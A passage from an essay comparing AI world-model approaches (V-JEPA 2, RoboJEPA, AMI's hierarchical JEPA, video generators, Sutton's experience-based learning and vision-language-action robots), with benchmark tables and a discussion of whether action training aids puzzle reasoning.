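The second stage used less than 62 hours of robot video, which included failed attempts and had no task labels. Assran and colleagues then tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements, after training Octo further on the same collection of recordings.

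| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is a lot to get from 62 hours, but the researchers helped the model. For the last two tasks they supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, so people had already divided each task into steps, as in MAKER. They also tried different camera positions until they found one that worked.

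They also tested LeCun's claim about pixels by adapting Nvidia's video generator Cosmos to plan for the same arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. This was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a better-tuned version might do better, but the difference in speed is large. A drawback of JEPA, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out, is that people cannot view its predictions as images, because they are only lists of numbers.

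Assran and colleagues, including LeCun, acknowledge that errors accumulate when their model bases new predictions on its earlier ones. LeCun has long made the same objection to language models.

V-JEPA 2 is far behind people at physical reasoning. When Meta connected the model's encoder to a language model, the combination scored 44.5% on Minimal Video Pairs. Each item in this test pairs two nearly identical videos that have the same question but different answers. A model must get both right, so guessing earns 25%. Krojer and colleagues (2025), who created the test, report that people score 92.9%. On IntPhys 2, which tests the ability to tell possible events from impossible ones, Bordes and colleagues (2025) found that people were almost perfect while most models did no better than chance.

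### More compute, and a limit in the data

Meta's successor has shown how far compute helps. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 public collections of robot recordings from 12 kinds of robot. All of them used the same frozen encoder. The researchers measured how far the predicted encodings drifted from the real ones over nine steps, and found that the error followed

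L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is training compute and E is the error that would remain however much compute they used. They fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones.

With the values that Zholus and colleagues fitted for real-robot video, raising compute from 10^21 to 10^22 arithmetic operations cuts the part of the error above E by about 58%. Under the law given earlier, the same increase cuts a language model's reducible loss by about 11%. But E is so large that little error remains to cut, and Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation on the available data. Those data include 6,692 hours of recorded actions, less than half the hours a four-year-old has been awake.

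In a simulated kitchen, abilities appeared in a regular order as compute grew:

| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (operations) |
|---|---|
| Moving the hand to a position | about 10^20 |
| Moving while holding an object | about 3 × 10^20 |
| Reaching around an obstacle | about 10^21 |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10^22 |

Compute alone did not produce this order. At first, smaller models often beat larger ones at reaching around the obstacle. The researchers had trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own output, but the task required longer plans. When they raised the number to ten steps for the last part of training, larger models did better, and E also fell.

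Scaling therefore works on video and action much as it does on text, if the training suits the task. The biggest of these runs used 9.5 × 10^22 operations, about 1/400 of what Meta used for the largest LLaMA 3.1, so there is room to use more. LeCun and the developers of language models disagree mostly about what data to train on and what to predict, and much less about whether size helps.

### What LeCun's company has published

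LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported that the company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old. By August 2026 it had published theoretical papers on joint embedding but no trained model or product, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. LeCun told the BBC in July that AMI would refine its model for the rest of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

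On 5 October, researchers released a paper and code for a hierarchical version of JEPA, in which the upper levels predict further ahead and hand sub-goals to the levels below. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his New York office to Paris, where the top level sets the sub-goal of getting to the airport, the next level that of taking a taxi, and the lowest that of going down to the street. In Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, according to French Tech Journal (2026). This is an advance in planning, because people had to supply the sub-goals for V-JEPA 2, but so far the published gain comes from a simulated maze.

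AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, claims less for world models than LeCun does. FutureSearch quotes him calling them "complementary" to language models. FutureSearch, whose forecaster admits to believing in language models, gives AMI a 15% chance of beating the leading ones on a recognised benchmark before 2028.

### Worlds made of video

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, is one of the video generators also called "world models". It turns a written description into a scene that a person can explore in real time, at 24 frames a second, and that stays consistent for a few minutes. A related product, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), generates up to a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses, and can reconstruct a real place in three dimensions from photographs. The company says that Atlas, too, improves with training compute.

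These systems predict how a scene will look, while V-JEPA 2 predicts only an encoding that a planner can compare with a goal. LeCun lists video generators among the things world models should not be. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *World models*, a review of work on robots and self-driving cars, that researchers too often judge world models by how realistic the pictures look. They say the useful measure is how much better a machine acts for the computation spent.

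An agent can practise inside realistic generated scenes, even if the generator is too slow to plan with. Google DeepMind, for example, has let its game-playing agent SIMA pursue goals in scenes that Genie 3 generated. But an agent that practises this way will also learn the generator's mistakes about physics.

### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton's proposal centres on practice. In his interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether what it did was right. Patel objected that imitating people might give a system a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton doubted this because he thinks that, without a goal, there is no standard for judging whether the starting point is knowledge.

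In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe agents that would act over months or years and learn from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than from a person's opinion of their answers. They argue that an agent trained only on human thought inherits human errors. One trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and would have needed to run experiments to find out otherwise.

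This proposal keeps the advice of *The Bitter Lesson* to rely on compute, but it conflicts with LeCun's proposal. LeCun tells researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, except when a plan does not turn out as the world model predicted. Sutton and LeCun agree that imitating text is not enough, but they disagree about what should replace it.

One of Silver and Sutton's own examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, is closer to current practice than to a robot in a kitchen. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error in a proof checker. Companies train reasoning models in much the same way. If that counts as experience, Sutton's method is already part of the systems he criticises, although those systems stop learning after release.

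### Language models with bodies

Some engineers have given language models bodies without waiting for a new architecture. A vision-language-action model starts from a language model that can process images and learns to produce robot movements. Zholus and colleagues tested two of them on a real arm beside RoboJEPA:

| Model | How a person sets the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
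| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Written instruction | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Written instruction | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The language-based models did better at the hardest task but much worse at the easier ones, so neither approach clearly wins. The researchers suspect that words like "lift" are rare in the recordings these models trained on. They caution against a direct comparison because a photograph and a sentence give a robot different information.

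Results outside the laboratory look better for the language-based approach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept on one kind of job, and if the rate applies to each part, the robot would still fail on 40 parts in every thousand. But V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA have no comparable results.

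General-purpose models can also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is far from reliable, and a factory is harder to work in than a simulation. The result still poses a problem for the view that understanding must begin with a body, because Astra's abilities began with text.

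### Whether action training helps with the puzzles

The critique needs evidence that a system trained on video or action reasons better about things that aren't physical, but nobody appears to have published any. There are no reported results for V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA or AMI's hierarchical model on the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing or any similar test of inference.

V-JEPA 2's way of planning would suit the Tower of Hanoi badly, even with real disks and a photograph of the finished tower, because it searches for actions that bring the scene closer to the photograph. After 127 moves of the eight-disk solution, the seven smaller disks are all on the spare peg and the goal peg is empty, so no disk is where the photograph shows it. A search guided by resemblance to the goal would not get that far unless it could look more than a hundred moves ahead. The arm would also be a problem, because if it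 placed each disk as reliably as V-JEPA 2 placed a cup, 80% of the time, it would complete the seven moves of the three-disk puzzle only 21% of the time. Sub-goals would help with the search, and a hierarchical model should be able to find ones like "move the seven smaller disks to the spare peg". AMI or anyone else could test this cheaply in simulation.

LeCun has changed what he says language models can't do. In 2024, he listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things they were not good for. By April 2026, he was asking why AI that can write code, prove theorems and win the International Mathematical Olympiad still can't clear a dinner table. That is a good question about robots, but by asking it he concedes most of the reasoning ability that the puzzles were supposed to show language models lack. He still says that agents built on language models cannot imagine the effects of their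 actions, although GPT-5.5 did this with the programs it wrote for ARC-AGI-3.

Models have improved at the puzzles by learning from the results of their own attempts, if attempts at written problems count. Reinforcement learning probably caused much of the improvement in Blocks World. This supports Sutton's view that systems should learn from consequences, but the consequences were scores from a program, and the models had already been trained on much of the web.
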